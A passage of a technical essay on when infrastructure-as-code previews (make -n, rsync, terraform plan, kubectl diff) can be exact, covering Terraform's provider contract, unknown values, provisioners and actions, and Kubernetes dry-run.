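# Why desired-state systems can show exact previews, and whether agent actions can

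## When a preview can be exact

Infrastructure as code is the practice of setting up servers, networks and other computing equipment from files that a program reads and carries out, instead of by hand. Several of these programs can show an engineer what they are about to change before they change it. Terraform, a tool for managing cloud resources, does this with the command `terraform plan`. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, `kubectl diff` previews what `kubectl apply` will do. A common explanation is that declarative files permit an exact preview and imperative ones do not.

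Suppose a company has two web servers and needs a third. An engineer can write a script that requests one new server from the cloud provider. Or she can write a file stating that there should be three web servers and give it to a tool, which counts two and requests one more. Either way, the company ends up with three. On a second run, the script would create a fourth server, while the tool would count three and do nothing.

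The script is imperative, meaning that it lists the steps to carry out, in order. The file is declarative, meaning that it describes the state the system should be in and leaves the steps to a tool. Microsoft's *Understand imperative versus declarative configuration* makes the same distinction. *Terraform* (2022), a paper on the tool, lists as an advantage of the declarative style that engineers can write down the desired state directly instead of defining every interim step, as an imperative language requires. Neither source mentions previews when it explains the distinction, and the script in the example is easy to preview. If two servers are running, anyone who knows what the script's one request does can work out beforehand that it will leave three.

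A resource is a thing that a tool manages, such as a server, a file or a database row, described by a fixed list of fields. An effect is a change that an action leaves in the world, as distinct from the command that caused it. A preview is a statement, made before execution, of what the execution will change, and its scope is the part of the world that it claims to cover. (The third server also adds to the company's monthly bill. A preview whose scope is servers is no less exact for leaving that out.)

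### Commands and effects

Much of what engineers call a preview is a list of commands. The model for it is `make`, an old tool for building programs from source files. A makefile lists the files to build, what each one depends on, and a recipe of shell commands for producing it. `make` uses modification times to find the files that are out of date, then runs their recipes. With the `-n` option, according to GNU's documentation, it prints those recipes and, with some exceptions, runs none of them. This is a dry run, in which a tool reports what it would do without doing it. In *Promises, Lies, and Dry-Run Mode*, O'Meara traced the widespread reliance on dry runs back to `make`.

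If a recipe consists of the line `./install.sh`, `make -n` prints `./install.sh`, whether the script copies one file or erases a disk. This is because `make` has a model of which files depend on which, but no model of what a shell command does. That hardly matters for a recipe like `cp a b`, since most readers know what `cp` does, but `make -n` always relies on the reader for that knowledge. It also walks through the dependencies as if every compile succeeds, as one contributor pointed out in *Dry-run / no-op mode* (2009), a mailing-list thread about the configuration tool Chef.

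Even under `-n`, `make` runs any recipe line that begins with `+` or contains `$(MAKE)`, and it also runs whatever recipes it needs to update included makefiles. GNU explains that the `$(MAKE)` rule exists because large projects call `make` again inside subdirectories, and the outer `make` has to start the inner one with `-n` to find out what it would do. But the rule covers the whole line, so if an engineer puts a deletion on the same line as a call to `$(MAKE)`, running a preview can delete files.

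A preview of effects lists changes instead. For example, `rsync`, a command for copying files between directories or machines, can list the files that a real run would change when used with `--dry-run` and `--itemize-changes`. According to the rsync manual, this list should be exactly the same on the dry run and the real run that follows, except in cases of deliberate trickery or failed system calls, and any other mismatch is a bug. This standard does not cover the rest of the output, such as the transfer statistics. A dry run sends no file data, so its count of bytes sent is too small.

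### What exactness means

Research on automated planning already has most of the notation. *Deliberation with Deterministic Models* (2016), a textbook chapter, describes a world by a set of states, a set of actions, and a function γ that maps a state and an action to the next state. It calls γ the prediction function and γ(s, a) the predicted outcome. The chapter notes that any such model is necessarily an imperfect approximation, so the actual outcome may differ from γ(s, a).

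Exactness is agreement between the two. Let a state *s* assign a value to every field of every resource. Let each action *a* have an effect function f_a, which takes the state before the action to the state that really follows it. A preview of *a* has a predicted state *p* and a scope *G*, which is a set of fields, and it is exact when

p(x) = f_a(s)(x) for every field x in G.

The equation also applies to fields that the preview shows as unchanged. If the action changes a field in *G* but the preview shows its old value, the equation fails for that field, so the definition rules out missing changes as well as misstated ones.

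A desired-state tool also has a declaration *d*, which gives values to some of the fields. The tool compares *s* with *d* and lists the fields on which they disagree, each with its old and new value. This list is the preview. The predicted state is *s* with the values of *d* written over it. This calculation doesn't use f_a, so the tool can do it without information about how the provider will handle its requests. The preview is therefore a reliable list of what the engineer wants changed, but it is a prediction only if we also assume that the tool's requests turn *s* into the predicted state and alter nothing else in the scope. A contributor to *Dry-run / no-op mode* who signed himself Dan made nearly the same distinction. He thought a dry run that reports what will happen was a fantasy, but one that reports what changes the tool would try to make was very useful.

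For example, an engineer manages a server and a DNS record. The server has a size, a disk image and a network address. The DNS record, which maps a name to an address, has a name, a lifetime in seconds and a target. The engineer wants a larger server and a shorter lifetime for the record, and she declares the record's target to be whatever address the server has.

| Field | Before | Declared | After, if the provider resizes in place | After, if the provider replaces the server |
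|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server: size | small | large | large | large |
| Server: image | v1 | v1 | v1 | v1 |
| Server: address | 10.0.0.5 | nothing | 10.0.0.5 | 10.0.0.9 |
| Record: name | www | www | www | www |
| Record: lifetime | 300 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Record: target | 10.0.0.5 | the server's address | 10.0.0.5 | 10.0.0.9 |

The "before" and "declared" columns differ in two fields, size and lifetime. If the provider can enlarge a running server, the predicted state matches the real one on all six fields and the preview is exact. If the provider has to destroy the server and build a larger one, the new server gets a new address and the record changes to match, so the same two-line preview misses both changes. The declaration is identical in both cases, and only f_a differs.

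A preview can also fall between exact and wrong. A tool might have a record that this provider resizes servers by replacing them, but no way to find out which address the new server will get. It can then list the changes to size and lifetime, and mark the address and the target as unknown values, which only execution will determine. Every value in this preview is correct and no change is left out, so it is exact except for the marked unknowns. It is much better than a wrong preview but less useful than an exact one, and it becomes less useful as more fields are marked unknown. If all six fields were marked unknown, the preview could never be wrong, but it would be useless.

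Shrinking the scope has a similar danger. If *G* contains only size, image, name and lifetime, the two-line preview is exact again even when the provider replaces the server, but it doesn't warn the engineer who approves it that the address will move. A claim that a tool gives exact previews therefore means little unless it states the scope. Traugott and Brown (2002), in *Why Order Matters*, made a related complaint about tools that bring a machine towards a declared baseline a few files at a time. Such tools always leave some files unmanaged, and it is undecidable whether differences among those files will disrupt a later change, because nobody has the full list of future changes or of the files they will depend on.

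### Four conditions

A tool has to write its preview from what is available before the run. If two situations look the same to it beforehand, it has to print the same preview for both, and if they then end differently within the scope, at least one of those previews is wrong. Exactness that doesn't rest on luck therefore requires that everything which affects the outcome be available in advance. For a run of *n* steps the outcome is f_n(… f_2(f_1(s)) …). A hidden difference can sit in the functions, in *s*, in the list of steps, or in some outside change that the formula leaves out. That gives four conditions:

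1. The tool has, or can compute, the effect function of every step.
2. The tool can read the state on which those functions depend.
3. The later steps are fixed, or the tool can compute them from its model.
4. Nothing else writes to that state between the reading and the end of the run.

A tool usually gets its effect functions from a closed resource model, a fixed set of resource types, fields and permitted changes that covers everything an operation can alter within the scope. *Rehearsal* (Shambaugh, Weiss and Guha, 2015) writes out such functions for Puppet, a tool whose configuration files, called manifests, declare the packages, files and user accounts that a machine should have. It translates each declared resource into a small program that makes directories, creates, copies and removes files, and tests whether a path exists. Each program is an explicit f_a, a function from a file system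 to either a new file system or an error. The programs have no loops, so they always terminate. Puppet has dozens of resource types to model, some with flags that change their behaviour drastically.

Shambaugh and colleagues give the example of a two-line Puppet manifest that requires Perl to be absent and the Go compiler to be present. On Ubuntu 14.04, the Go compiler depends on Perl. If Puppet removes Perl and then installs Go, the package manager reinstalls Perl. If Puppet installs Go first, removing Perl also removes Go. Puppet reports no error in either case. The difference between the current state and the declared one is easy to compute, even though no Ubuntu 14.04 machine can be in the declared state. Shambaugh and colleagues conclude that Puppet should reject the manifest, because no added ordering can repair it.

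Reading the state is a separate difficulty. *Automated Planning and Acting*, the textbook that contains the planning chapter, says that an actor can rarely know the current value of every variable, or keep that knowledge up to date as the world changes. The condition requires knowing only the fields that affect the outcome. For example, overwriting a file with fixed text gives the same contents whatever was there before. But there can be surprisingly many relevant fields. Traugott and Brown were writing about tools that run on the machine they alter, where a change can modify the tool or the system underneath it, and so affect what the next change does. In the notation above, the tool's own program files and libraries belong to *s*. They concluded that the behaviour of changes may be hard to predict and that testing is unavoidable. Their argument applies less to a tool that sends requests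 to a cloud provider from somewhere else, because the requests don't modify the tool.

Such a tool has trouble reading the current state, because a cloud has no central record of what it contains. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes three versions of the state in Terraform: the configuration that engineers write, a local file in which Terraform records the resources it manages, and the remote state, which the provider returns one resource at a time. By default, Terraform checks its record against the remote objects before it plans. An option skips this check to save time, but HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, says in its reference page *terraform plan command* that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. Even the default check misses a server that somebody created outside the tool, because such a server is in neither the configuration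 nor the local file. If the company in the opening example already had one, a tool that relies on this kind of record would count two servers and preview "one server to add". The preview would be exact for the servers the tool manages, but the company would end up with four.

The steps themselves may depend on what happens. A preview can still be exact if the tool can compute the dependence in advance. For "delete the log if it is larger than a gigabyte", it can read the size and determine whether the log will be deleted. A step such as "restart whichever servers fail the health check" is observation-dependent, meaning that its content, or whether it occurs, depends on a result obtained during the run. Adam Jacob of Opscode, the company behind Chef, admitted in the 2009 thread that declaring resources does not prevent this, since a Chef run can search the whole infrastructure and change its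 own list of resources as it goes.

An ordinary program can also have fixed steps, without a desired-state language, if its programmer arranges for it. *In praise of --dry-run* (Stevens, 2021) splits a small tool that deletes every file matching a pattern into two functions. `gather` turns the patterns into a list of files, and `execute` deletes the files on that list. The dry run prints the list and stops. Because `execute` receives only the list, a programmer cannot accidentally add a step that the list omits, and a compiler can check that the two functions fit together.

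In Stevens's design, the preview can still go out of date before the real run. Someone who runs the tool dry, reads the list and then runs it for real will run `gather` twice, and files may have appeared in between. HashiCorp gives the same warning about Terraform plans that engineers make only for review: other changes to the target system in the meantime can make the final effect differ from the plan. Terraform can save a plan to a file and execute it later, which keeps the steps as they were when approved, but the target system can still change after the plan is saved. Terraform also takes a lock during an operation to stop other people from running commands against the same workspace, but the lock doesn't stop a colleague from changing a server through the provider's own website.

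None of the four conditions mentions declarative syntax. A declaration does give the tool a candidate for the predicted state, because it contains the values the engineer wants. The manifest with Perl and Go supplied such a candidate, but that state was impossible. `rsync`, meanwhile, is meant to produce an exact list of changes from a plain command. It could be called a desired-state tool, with the source directory as the declaration, and Traugott and Brown credit it with a rudimentary form of convergence on a baseline. Stevens's list of files could even be read as a declaration that those files be absent. But if any program with a predictable result counts as declarative, the common claim is true by definition and explains nothing. If "declarative" keeps its ordinary meaning, the claim is about how often tools built around declarations meet the four conditions, which depends on the tools.

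## Terraform: what it can plan and what it cannot

Terraform gets its effect functions from plug-ins. The main program, Terraform Core, reads the configuration, orders the changes and prints the plan, but it has no information about how Amazon or Microsoft enlarges a server. That information is in a provider, a plug-in that developers write for one service. The provider turns Terraform's requests into calls to the service's API, the interface through which programs control it. *Metamorphic Testing for Infrastructure-as-Code Engines* (Spielmann, Zakhour et al., 2026) describes the same division in Terraform and two similar tools, Pulumi and OpenTofu. Whether a Terraform plan is exact therefore depends largely on what developers put into the provider and on how Core handles their mistakes.

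### From configuration to plan

Suppose the server from the earlier example sits behind a load balancer, which passes incoming requests to a list of targets. The configuration gives the server a size and a disk image. It gives the target a port and sets the target's address to whatever address the server has. The engineer changes the image from v1 to v2. This service cannot swap the image of an existing server, so Terraform must destroy the server and create another, which will get a new address.

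Terraform first refreshes its record by reading both resources from the service. The refreshed record is the prior state, in which the server has image v1, ID `srv-1` and address 10.0.0.5. (Terraform 1.17 adds an option, `-minimal-refresh`, that refreshes only the resources with proposed changes, according to the copy of the official notes in Releasebot's *Terraform Updates & Release Notes* (2026). With that option, a plan could miss a change that somebody made by hand to any other resource.)

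Core then merges the configuration with the prior state. The result keeps every value the configuration sets, and the prior state fills in the computed attributes, which are fields the provider may set itself. HashiCorp calls this result the proposed new state. In the example, it has image v2, ID `srv-1` and address 10.0.0.5. This is the simple prediction from the previous section, and it is wrong about the ID and the address.

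Core passes the proposed state to the provider's `PlanResourceChange` function, which corrects it and returns the planned new state. HashiCorp's *Plan modification* describes the steps in the current framework for writing providers. The framework first fills in default values. If the result differs from the current state in any way, the framework marks as unknown every computed attribute that the configuration leaves unset. Then it runs the developer's own rules, called plan modifiers. One of them, `RequiresReplace`, marks a field whose change forces Terraform to replace the whole resource. In this example, the developer has attached it to the image field.

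Terraform handles resources in the order of their dependencies, so the load balancer's target comes next. Its address refers to the server's address, which is now unknown, and so the target's address becomes unknown too. HashiCorp's *Terraform data concepts* explains the same mechanism with one resource that uses another's ID. Terraform prints these values as "(known after apply)". In simplified form, the engineer sees this:

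```
-/+ server.web must be replaced
      ~ id      = "srv-1" -> (known after apply)
      ~ image   = "v1" -> "v2"  # forces replacement
      ~ address = "10.0.0.5" -> (known after apply)

  ~ balancer_target.web will be updated in-place
      ~ address = "10.0.0.5" -> (known after apply)

Plan: 1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

If she approves the plan, the provider destroys the old server, creates the new one and returns the new state with a value in every field. Core puts the new address into the target's configuration, then calls the provider to plan the target again and then to update it.

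| Field | Configuration | Prior state | Planned new state | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server: size | small | small | small | small |
| Server: image | v2 | v1 | v2 | v2 |
| Server: ID | nothing | srv-1 | unknown | srv-2 |
| Server: address | nothing | 10.0.0.5 | unknown | 10.0.0.9 |
| Target: port | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Target: address | the server's address | 10.0.0.5 | unknown | 10.0.0.9 |

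This preview is exact except for the values marked as unknown, because a developer wrote a rule into the provider, attached to one field, that the service replaces the server when that field changes.

By default, Terraform destroys the old server before it creates the new one, so for a while the load balancer sends requests to 10.0.0.5, where there is no server. The plan doesn't show this gap because it covers only the values at the end of the run. An engineer can avoid the gap by setting `create_before_destroy`, which reverses the order.

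### The provider contract

Nothing described so far stops a developer from writing a bad `PlanResourceChange`. Core therefore checks each provider's answers against each other. It asks for a plan twice, once before the engineer approves and once during the apply, when the values from earlier resources are available. Let p₁(x) be the value of field *x* in the approved plan, p₂(x) its value in the second plan, and r(x) the value that the provider returns after making the change. HashiCorp requires that

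p₂(x) = p₁(x) wherever p₁(x) is known,

r(x) = p₂(x) wherever p₂(x) is known,

and that r(x) is known for every field. It follows that r(x) = p₁(x) for every known value in the approved plan, which is the exactness equation with the provider's answer in place of the real outcome. An unknown field can take any value of its type. In the example, the target's address could turn out to be 10.0.0.9 or any other piece of text, but its port has to be 80. If the provider returns a different port, Terraform reports the error "Provider produced inconsistent result".

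A provider could satisfy these equations by marking every field unknown. To prevent that, HashiCorp also requires the plan to keep any value that the configuration sets. (The provider may instead return the prior value if the difference doesn't matter in practice, such as extra spaces in a JSON document.) Computed attributes are therefore the only fields a provider can choose to mark unknown.

Marking a value as unknown is still the safer choice for a provider's developer, because an unknown value can never cause an inconsistency error. The framework does this by default. If an engineer changes only the server's label, the framework marks the ID and the address as unknown, although neither is likely to change. A developer who is sure that a field stays the same can attach the `UseStateForUnknown` modifier, which copies the old value into the plan. If she is wrong about the address, and the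 service moves the server during an update, the plan will show the old address as a known value and the apply will end in an error. To make plans more informative, developers therefore have to predict how the service behaves and risk an error if they are wrong.

The check relies on the provider for r(x), so a provider that returned the planned values without reading the server back would always pass. The error also comes too late to protect the engineer who approved the plan, because the service has already made the change. But the contract does turn a wrong preview into a visible bug that users can report. The check can also raise false alarms. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* describes a case in which Terraform creates a network rule on Amazon's cloud, looks it up, and doesn't find it. The usual cause is that the cloud takes time to show new resources to every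 reader, so the plan may have been right.

The contract covers only the schema, the list of fields that the developer has defined for each type of resource. If creating a server also creates a default network interface, the provider can report the interface only through computed attributes that its developer has defined for this purpose. An effect that no attribute describes does not appear in the preview.

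Terraform had declarative files before it had this contract. HashiCorp's *Terraform 0.12 Compatibility for Providers* explains that in version 0.11 and earlier, Core accepted and saved results that contradicted the plan. Usually nobody noticed, but sometimes the contradiction caused a confusing error in a later resource. In 0.12, Core began to compare the result with the plan. This is good evidence against the idea that the declarative style makes a preview exact.

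Core doesn't raise these errors for providers written with the original SDK, the older library for building them. According to *Context around the log entry*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, this is because Terraform 0.11 had no concept of null, the value that stands for "not set". The old SDK fills in unset values with placeholders, so its plans disagree with the configuration in ways that are usually harmless. Core instead logs a warning that the provider produced an invalid plan, but that "we are tolerating it because it is using the legacy plugin SDK", as worded in HashiCorp's *data consistency errors*. Engineers see the warning only if they turn on logging.

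Some of the violations cause errors in other resources. *Terraform WARN*, another forum thread, describes a resource B that uses a value from a resource A. Terraform treats A's known values as final and plans B with them. If A's provider uses the old SDK and changes one of those values during the apply, Core allows the change. B's second plan then differs from its first, and Terraform reports an inconsistent final plan for B, although A's provider caused the problem. In the load balancer example, the engineer would get an error about the target because the server's provider had wrongly planned a fixed address.

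Core itself also has no equivalent check. Spielmann and colleagues cite reports from Terraform's issue tracker in which Core found a circular dependency where none existed, or lost a dependency between two resources and left their order undefined. They warn that such a bug can omit a resource or compute a wrong difference while the deployment appears to succeed. Their testing tool looks for these bugs by running equivalent sequences of configurations and checking that each ends in the same set of resources. It reached 98 statements of Terraform's code that the existing tests had missed, and Terraform's maintainers merged three of the resulting test cases. These results are evidence of gaps in the tests, but we can infer little from them about how often Core's plans are wrong.

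### When the number of resources is unknown

An unknown address leaves a gap in only one line of the plan, but if the number of servers is unknown, Terraform can't determine how many lines the plan should have. A configuration can set that number with `count`, which makes a given number of copies of a resource, or `for_each`, which makes one copy for each key in a collection. If either depends on a value that won't be known until the apply, ordinary Terraform does not produce a plan.

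*Error*, a guide from the infrastructure company Cloud Posse, demonstrates this with a resource that picks a random integer, 1 or 2, and a second resource whose `count` is that integer. On the first run, planning fails. If the engineer uses the `-target` option to create only the random integer, Terraform records its value in the state, and the next full plan succeeds with the same configuration. This makes the error hard to catch in reusable modules. A module's tests may use a fixed number, while a user supplies one that depends on a resource that doesn't exist yet.

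Some of these failures come from limits in Terraform's analysis. In another of Cloud Posse's examples, the random integer chooses between two lists of subnets, and Terraform should create one resource for each subnet in the chosen list. Both lists have two entries, so there should be two resources either way. The plan still fails, because Terraform treats the chosen list as unknown and doesn't compare the lengths of the two lists. The plan succeeds if the engineer writes out a new list with two entries, each taken from whichever list the integer selects. The entries are still unknown, but the code shows that there are two. Functions that can shorten a list, such as one that removes duplicates, make the length unknown again.

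Cloud Posse says Terraform is this strict because it always requires explicit approval before it creates or destroys a resource. Refusing to plan for an unknown number of servers also keeps the preview exact, since the plan would otherwise leave some out or rely on a guess.

HashiCorp has been working on a third possibility. In the source code, it describes how Core would save what it can work out as "deferred changes" instead of ending with an error, and continue to later resources to gather as much information as possible. An engineer who turned this on with the `-allow-deferral` option could apply the part of the plan that is ready, then make another plan for the rest. The August 2026 notes for an alpha version of 1.17, which Releasebot reproduces, still describe the option as an experiment that stable releases do not include. The notes for the October release candidates do not list it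 as a new feature. In current stable versions, then, an unknown `count` in an ordinary configuration still makes planning fail.

The exception is Stacks, HashiCorp's system for deploying several Terraform configurations together as components. According to a comment in HashiCorp's source code for version 1.13.3, the Stacks runtime supports deferral and the ordinary one does not. When a component has an unknown `for_each`, Terraform plans a single placeholder copy, with a wildcard for its key and unknown values for whatever depends on that key, and marks the run as deferred. The machine-readable form of a plan can also include this information, since austinvalle (2024) added to *tfjson* a list of deferred changes and a field that records whether the plan is complete.

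A deferred plan covers less than the engineer asked for, but Terraform labels it as incomplete, so she isn't misled about what she is approving. She does have to approve more than once. Cloud Posse's readers already do something similar by hand with `-target`.

### Updates that never happen

A plan can also list too much. Terraform configurations can contain data sources, which look up information without managing the thing they describe. An engineer can add `depends_on` to a data source to make Terraform wait for some resource before doing the lookup. If that resource is about to change, the change might affect the answer, so Terraform postpones the lookup until the apply and treats the answer as unknown. Every resource that uses the answer then appears in the plan as an update.

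In an example from a HashiCorp support article, an engineer changes a text field in one resource from `test1` to `test-x`. A data source depends on that resource, and a second resource gets its text from the data source. The plan lists the second resource as "will be updated in-place", with its text going from `some data example` to "(known after apply)". The summary line reads "0 to add, 2 to change, 0 to destroy". During the apply, Terraform reads the data source, finds the same text as before, and leaves the second resource alone, so the final summary reports one change.

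The plan listed an update that didn't happen, so its count of two was also wrong. The values it stated were all correct, because Terraform had marked the new text as unknown, and it turned out to be the same as the old text. This kind of error is safer than omitting a change that does happen, since nothing happened that the engineer hadn't approved. But if most of the updates in a long plan never happen, she may stop reading them carefully and overlook one that does.

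HashiCorp recommends removing `depends_on` and letting Terraform infer dependencies from the values that resources use. This can make the plan more accurate without changing the servers or networks that the configuration describes, so two configurations with the same desired state can produce plans of different accuracy.

### Plans that fail during apply

A plan describes the state after all of its steps have succeeded. The service can still reject one of them.

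Qiu, Kon and colleagues (2024), in *Unearthing Semantic Checks for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Programs*, studied such rejections on Microsoft's cloud, Azure. One of their examples puts a virtual machine and its network card in different regions, and gives two subnets overlapping address ranges. Azure forbids both, but Terraform compiles the configuration without an error. To find more such rules, they built a tool, Zodiac, that derives candidate rules from patterns in Terraform files on GitHub. It then tests each candidate by deploying two configurations, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it. A rule counts as valid if the first deploys and the second fails. Zodiac found 510 valid rules for 52 types of resource.

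Qiu and colleagues also recorded where the rule-breaking deployments went wrong:

| Point at which the problem appears | Share of test cases |
|---|---|
| The provider's own checks, before it sends a request | 9.00% |
| Comparison with what already exists in the cloud | 5.84% |
| The request to create the resource | 74.94% |
| Waiting for a slow resource to finish | 7.79% |
| Comparison after the deployment | 2.43% |

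The provider's own checks run during deployment, so even those 9% come after the engineer has approved. `terraform validate`, a command that checks a configuration without deploying it, flagged only 11.74% of about 500 faulty configurations, mostly for general syntax problems. It found the actual rule violation in about 4%.

These percentages come from configurations that Zodiac built to fail, so they don't measure how often a real apply fails. The closest figure Qiu and colleagues give for real projects is that 85 of the repositories they tested, or 2.0%, broke at least one of the rules. They also found four faulty examples in the official documentation for the Azure provider.

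The smallest group in the table is the most troubling for anyone who relies on previews because these failures, unlike the others, produce no error message. The apply finishes, but the cloud doesn't match the configuration, typically because one new resource has overridden another. For example, Azure lets a subnet have only one route table. If a configuration attaches two, the plan shows both attachments, but the engineer ends up with one.

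A provider's developers could in principle add fixed rules like these to the planning step. Shortages are harder to predict, because they depend on what the service has available at the moment of the request. HashiCorp's help centre lists support articles on a Google error for exceeding a quota and on a "ServiceBusy" error during apply. *Automated System Performance Testing at MongoDB* (2020) describes a capacity shortage. MongoDB's engineers used Terraform to set up server clusters for tests, and for a time they reused the clusters between tests. When they began to destroy each cluster and create a fresh one, Amazon sometimes returned an `InsufficientInstanceCapacity` error. They could not shut down a number of servers and count on starting the same number again straight away. They suspected that their special server settings contributed to the problem.

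This matters for the plan in the worked example, which replaces one server by destroying it and creating another. If the service has no capacity for the new server once the old one is destroyed, only the destruction happens, even though the engineer approved "1 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy".

In the notation of the previous section, the plan describes f_n(… f_1(s) …), but a failure at step *k* + 1 leaves the system at f_k(… f_1(s) …), a state the engineer never saw in the preview. Terraform doesn't undo the completed steps. Classmethod's *Recovered from remote state after Terraform apply failed midway* describes an apply on version 1.15.8 that stopped because the account lacked some permissions. The engineer compared Terraform's output, its recorded state and the responses from Amazon's API to find which resources existed, added the missing permissions, and made a new plan from the recorded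 state. This recovery depended on Terraform's record of each resource, and Terraform has no such record for the steps in the rest of this section.

### Provisioners

After a server is created, someone often still has to install software on it or register it with another system. Terraform can do this with a provisioner, a script it runs on the engineer's machine or a remote one when it creates or destroys a resource. HashiCorp's *Provisioners* calls them a last resort. One reason it gives is that Terraform cannot model them in a plan "because they can in principle take any action".

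Suppose the engineer attaches a provisioner to the new server, with a script that installs a web application and adds an entry to a shared database. The plan still shows the server's fields, but not the script, the application or the database entry. She can read the script in the configuration file, but as with `make -n`, she has to work out its effects herself.

Provisioners can also make plans misleading in less obvious ways. By default, a provisioner runs only when Terraform creates its resource. If the engineer adds one to a server that already exists, Terraform plans no change and doesn't run the script until it replaces the server, perhaps months later for an unrelated reason. A provisioner can instead run just before Terraform destroys a resource, for example to copy data off a server. But if the engineer removes the resource from the configuration, she removes the provisioner with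 it, and Terraform destroys the server without running the script. To make the script run, she has to set the resource's `count` to 0, apply that change, and only then delete the block. Both methods produce a plan to destroy one server, though only the second saves the data.

When a provisioner fails, Terraform has no record of how far the script got. By default, it marks the new resource as tainted, and the next apply destroys and recreates it. HashiCorp explains that Terraform cannot determine what the script does, so recreating the resource is the only way to be sure it is set up properly. This doesn't undo changes the script made elsewhere. If the script added the database entry before it failed, replacing the server may leave two entries.

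HashiCorp suggests alternatives, which improve the preview to different degrees. One is to pass the script to the service as a field of the server, which then runs it on first boot. The field's value is known, so the contract covers it and the plan can show it exactly. This turns an imperative step into a declared field, but the plan still doesn't show what the script will do when it runs. Another is to run the script earlier, while building a disk image, and then create servers from that image. The software is then installed before Terraform makes its plan, so the engineer can inspect or test the image first instead of predicting the script's effects.

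### Actions

Terraform 1.14, which HashiCorp was testing in October 2025, lets the plan include imperative steps called actions. A provider's developers define the actions, and engineers can use them in their configurations. HashiCorp (2025) presents actions as a way to codify tasks outside Terraform's normal model of creating, reading, updating and deleting resources. Schmidt, an engineer on the Terraform Core team, gives examples on his personal blog: restarting a service, clearing a cache, sending a message to a chat channel, or configuring a machine with Ansible, a tool that runs lists of tasks on servers. Engineers had been doing these things with provisioners, or with data sources that did more than look something up.

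An action block has a type, a label and arguments. HashiCorp's *Invoke an action* uses the type `aws_lambda_invoke`, which runs a function on Amazon's Lambda service and takes the function's name and input as arguments. The engineer can attach the action to a resource so that it runs after Terraform creates or updates that resource. She can also run it alone from the command line with `-invoke`, or add that option to `terraform plan` to plan only that action.

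According to Schmidt, the plan lists each action under the resource that triggers it. If the engineer attaches a `db_init` action to the new server, the plan shows that Terraform will replace the server and then invoke `aws_lambda_invoke.db_init`, but not which tables the function will create or whether it will delete any data. During the apply, Terraform reports when the action starts and finishes.

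| | Resource change | Provisioner | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the plan shows | Each changed field, with its new value or an unknown mark | Only the resource to which the script belongs | The action's name, under the change that triggers it |
| What Terraform records of the effects | Every field in the schema | Nothing | Nothing |
| Whether a later plan can detect that somebody undid the effect | Yes, after a refresh | No | No |

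The missing record is part of the design. Schmidt advises developers to use actions only for operations that return no data and change no resource's recorded state. This partly protects the rest of the plan, because no resource can take a value from an action, so an action cannot make other values in the plan unknown. But the rule covers only Terraform's record, and an action can still change the real resource. HashiCorp's *Terraform actions* mentions power cycling virtual machines on Azure. If a restart gave the server a new address, the load balancer would keep the old one until a later run. The contract wouldn't catch this, because the provider would have returned the server's new state before the action ran.

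Supporters of actions have a good case that actions improve on what came before. At HashiCorp's 2025 conference, TechTarget reported, co-founder Armon Dadgar called them "super-provisioners" and cited jobs such as upgrading firmware, which engineers had to arrange by hand because they involve no change to a resource's definition. Ned Bellavance, a technical educator, told TechTarget that provisioners break Terraform's workflow, while actions keep to its core principles. Schmidt adds that an engineer can see in the configuration when and how a database gets its initial data, without searching through shell scripts. Naming these steps in the plan also makes it more useful to reviewers.

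But HashiCorp's objection to provisioners also applies to many actions, because a Lambda function or a list of Ansible tasks can in principle do anything its permissions allow. Bellavance is right about the workflow, since the engineer still plans, approves and applies, but she now approves an action without a prediction of its effects. She could also trust a plan that mixes resources and actions too much if she assumes every line is equally well founded. The reported complaints are milder. Pato Arvizu, a reliability engineer interviewed by TechTarget, worried that programs that check Terraform files would have to change to handle the new syntax, but thought actions seemed "like a net positive".

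How much an action's name helps reviewers depends on the action. Most engineers can predict the effects of clearing a cache from the action's name and arguments, because the operation is narrow. With `aws_lambda_invoke`, they can see which function will run but not what it does. Replacing a provisioner with either kind of action only adds to the information reviewers have. When a team moves a step into Terraform that it used to run separately, the step is no more dangerous than before, but the plan now includes a step whose effects Terraform cannot predict.

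Actions have since gained more of the features of provisioners, but these additions don't predict an action's effects. According to the release notes that Releasebot reproduces, version 1.16, from August 2026, lets an action run before or after Terraform destroys a resource. Engineers can also choose whether a failed action halts the run, taints the resource or is ignored.

A provider creates a server much as it runs a Lambda function, by sending requests to an API. The server gets a detailed preview because a developer has listed its fields, written a function that predicts them, and accepted a check on the prediction. A developer could probably do the same for some actions, such as restarting a server, which has a small and well-known set of effects on the server's fields. Schmidt mentions that future versions may let actions change the state of resources, and if Terraform had to plan those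 changes first, the contract could cover them. It still couldn't cover a function that runs arbitrary code unless the function's author also described what the code does.

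## Kubernetes: previewing one object but not its controllers

`kubectl diff` previews how `kubectl apply` would change the stored description of the desired state, but not what Kubernetes will do in response. `kubectl apply` sends the description to a program called the API server, which stores it. Other programs, called controllers, then do the work. `kubectl apply` can therefore finish before the work has begun, whereas `terraform apply` finishes only after Terraform has made its changes or reported an error.

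### The API server and the controllers

A Kubernetes cluster consists of machines, called nodes, that run software in pods. A pod holds one or more containers, which are programs packaged with the files they need. Engineers rarely create pods directly, and instead write an object such as a Deployment, which might specify that three pods should run a certain container image, and send it to the API server.

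The API server edits and checks an object before storing it, a process called admission. Some of these edits and checks are built in, and administrators can add more as webhooks, separate programs that the API server contacts during the request. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, mutating webhooks run first and can change the object, for example to fill in a company's defaults. The server then validates the result, and finally validating webhooks can reject it.

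*Nagare Media Engine* (2025), a paper on a system for processing video with Kubernetes, points out that the server informs the controllers only after it has stored the object. A controller is a loop that compares the desired state with the current one and makes or requests changes to bring them closer. Kubernetes' *Controllers* compares it to a thermostat. Most controllers act by sending requests to the API server, and other controllers react to those. Some also change things outside the cluster, such as the number of machines it has. Because work keeps arriving and things keep failing, the cluster may never reach a stable state.

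### Stopping before storage

The older preview, `kubectl apply --dry-run=client`, prints the object that `kubectl` would send, without sending it. Kubernetes' *APIServer dry-run and kubectl diff* explains that this was not enough because the server may fill in unexpected defaults, webhooks may change fields, and merging the new version with the existing object can have surprising results, such as a reordered list. A client-side dry run shows none of these changes and misses errors that only the server checks for.

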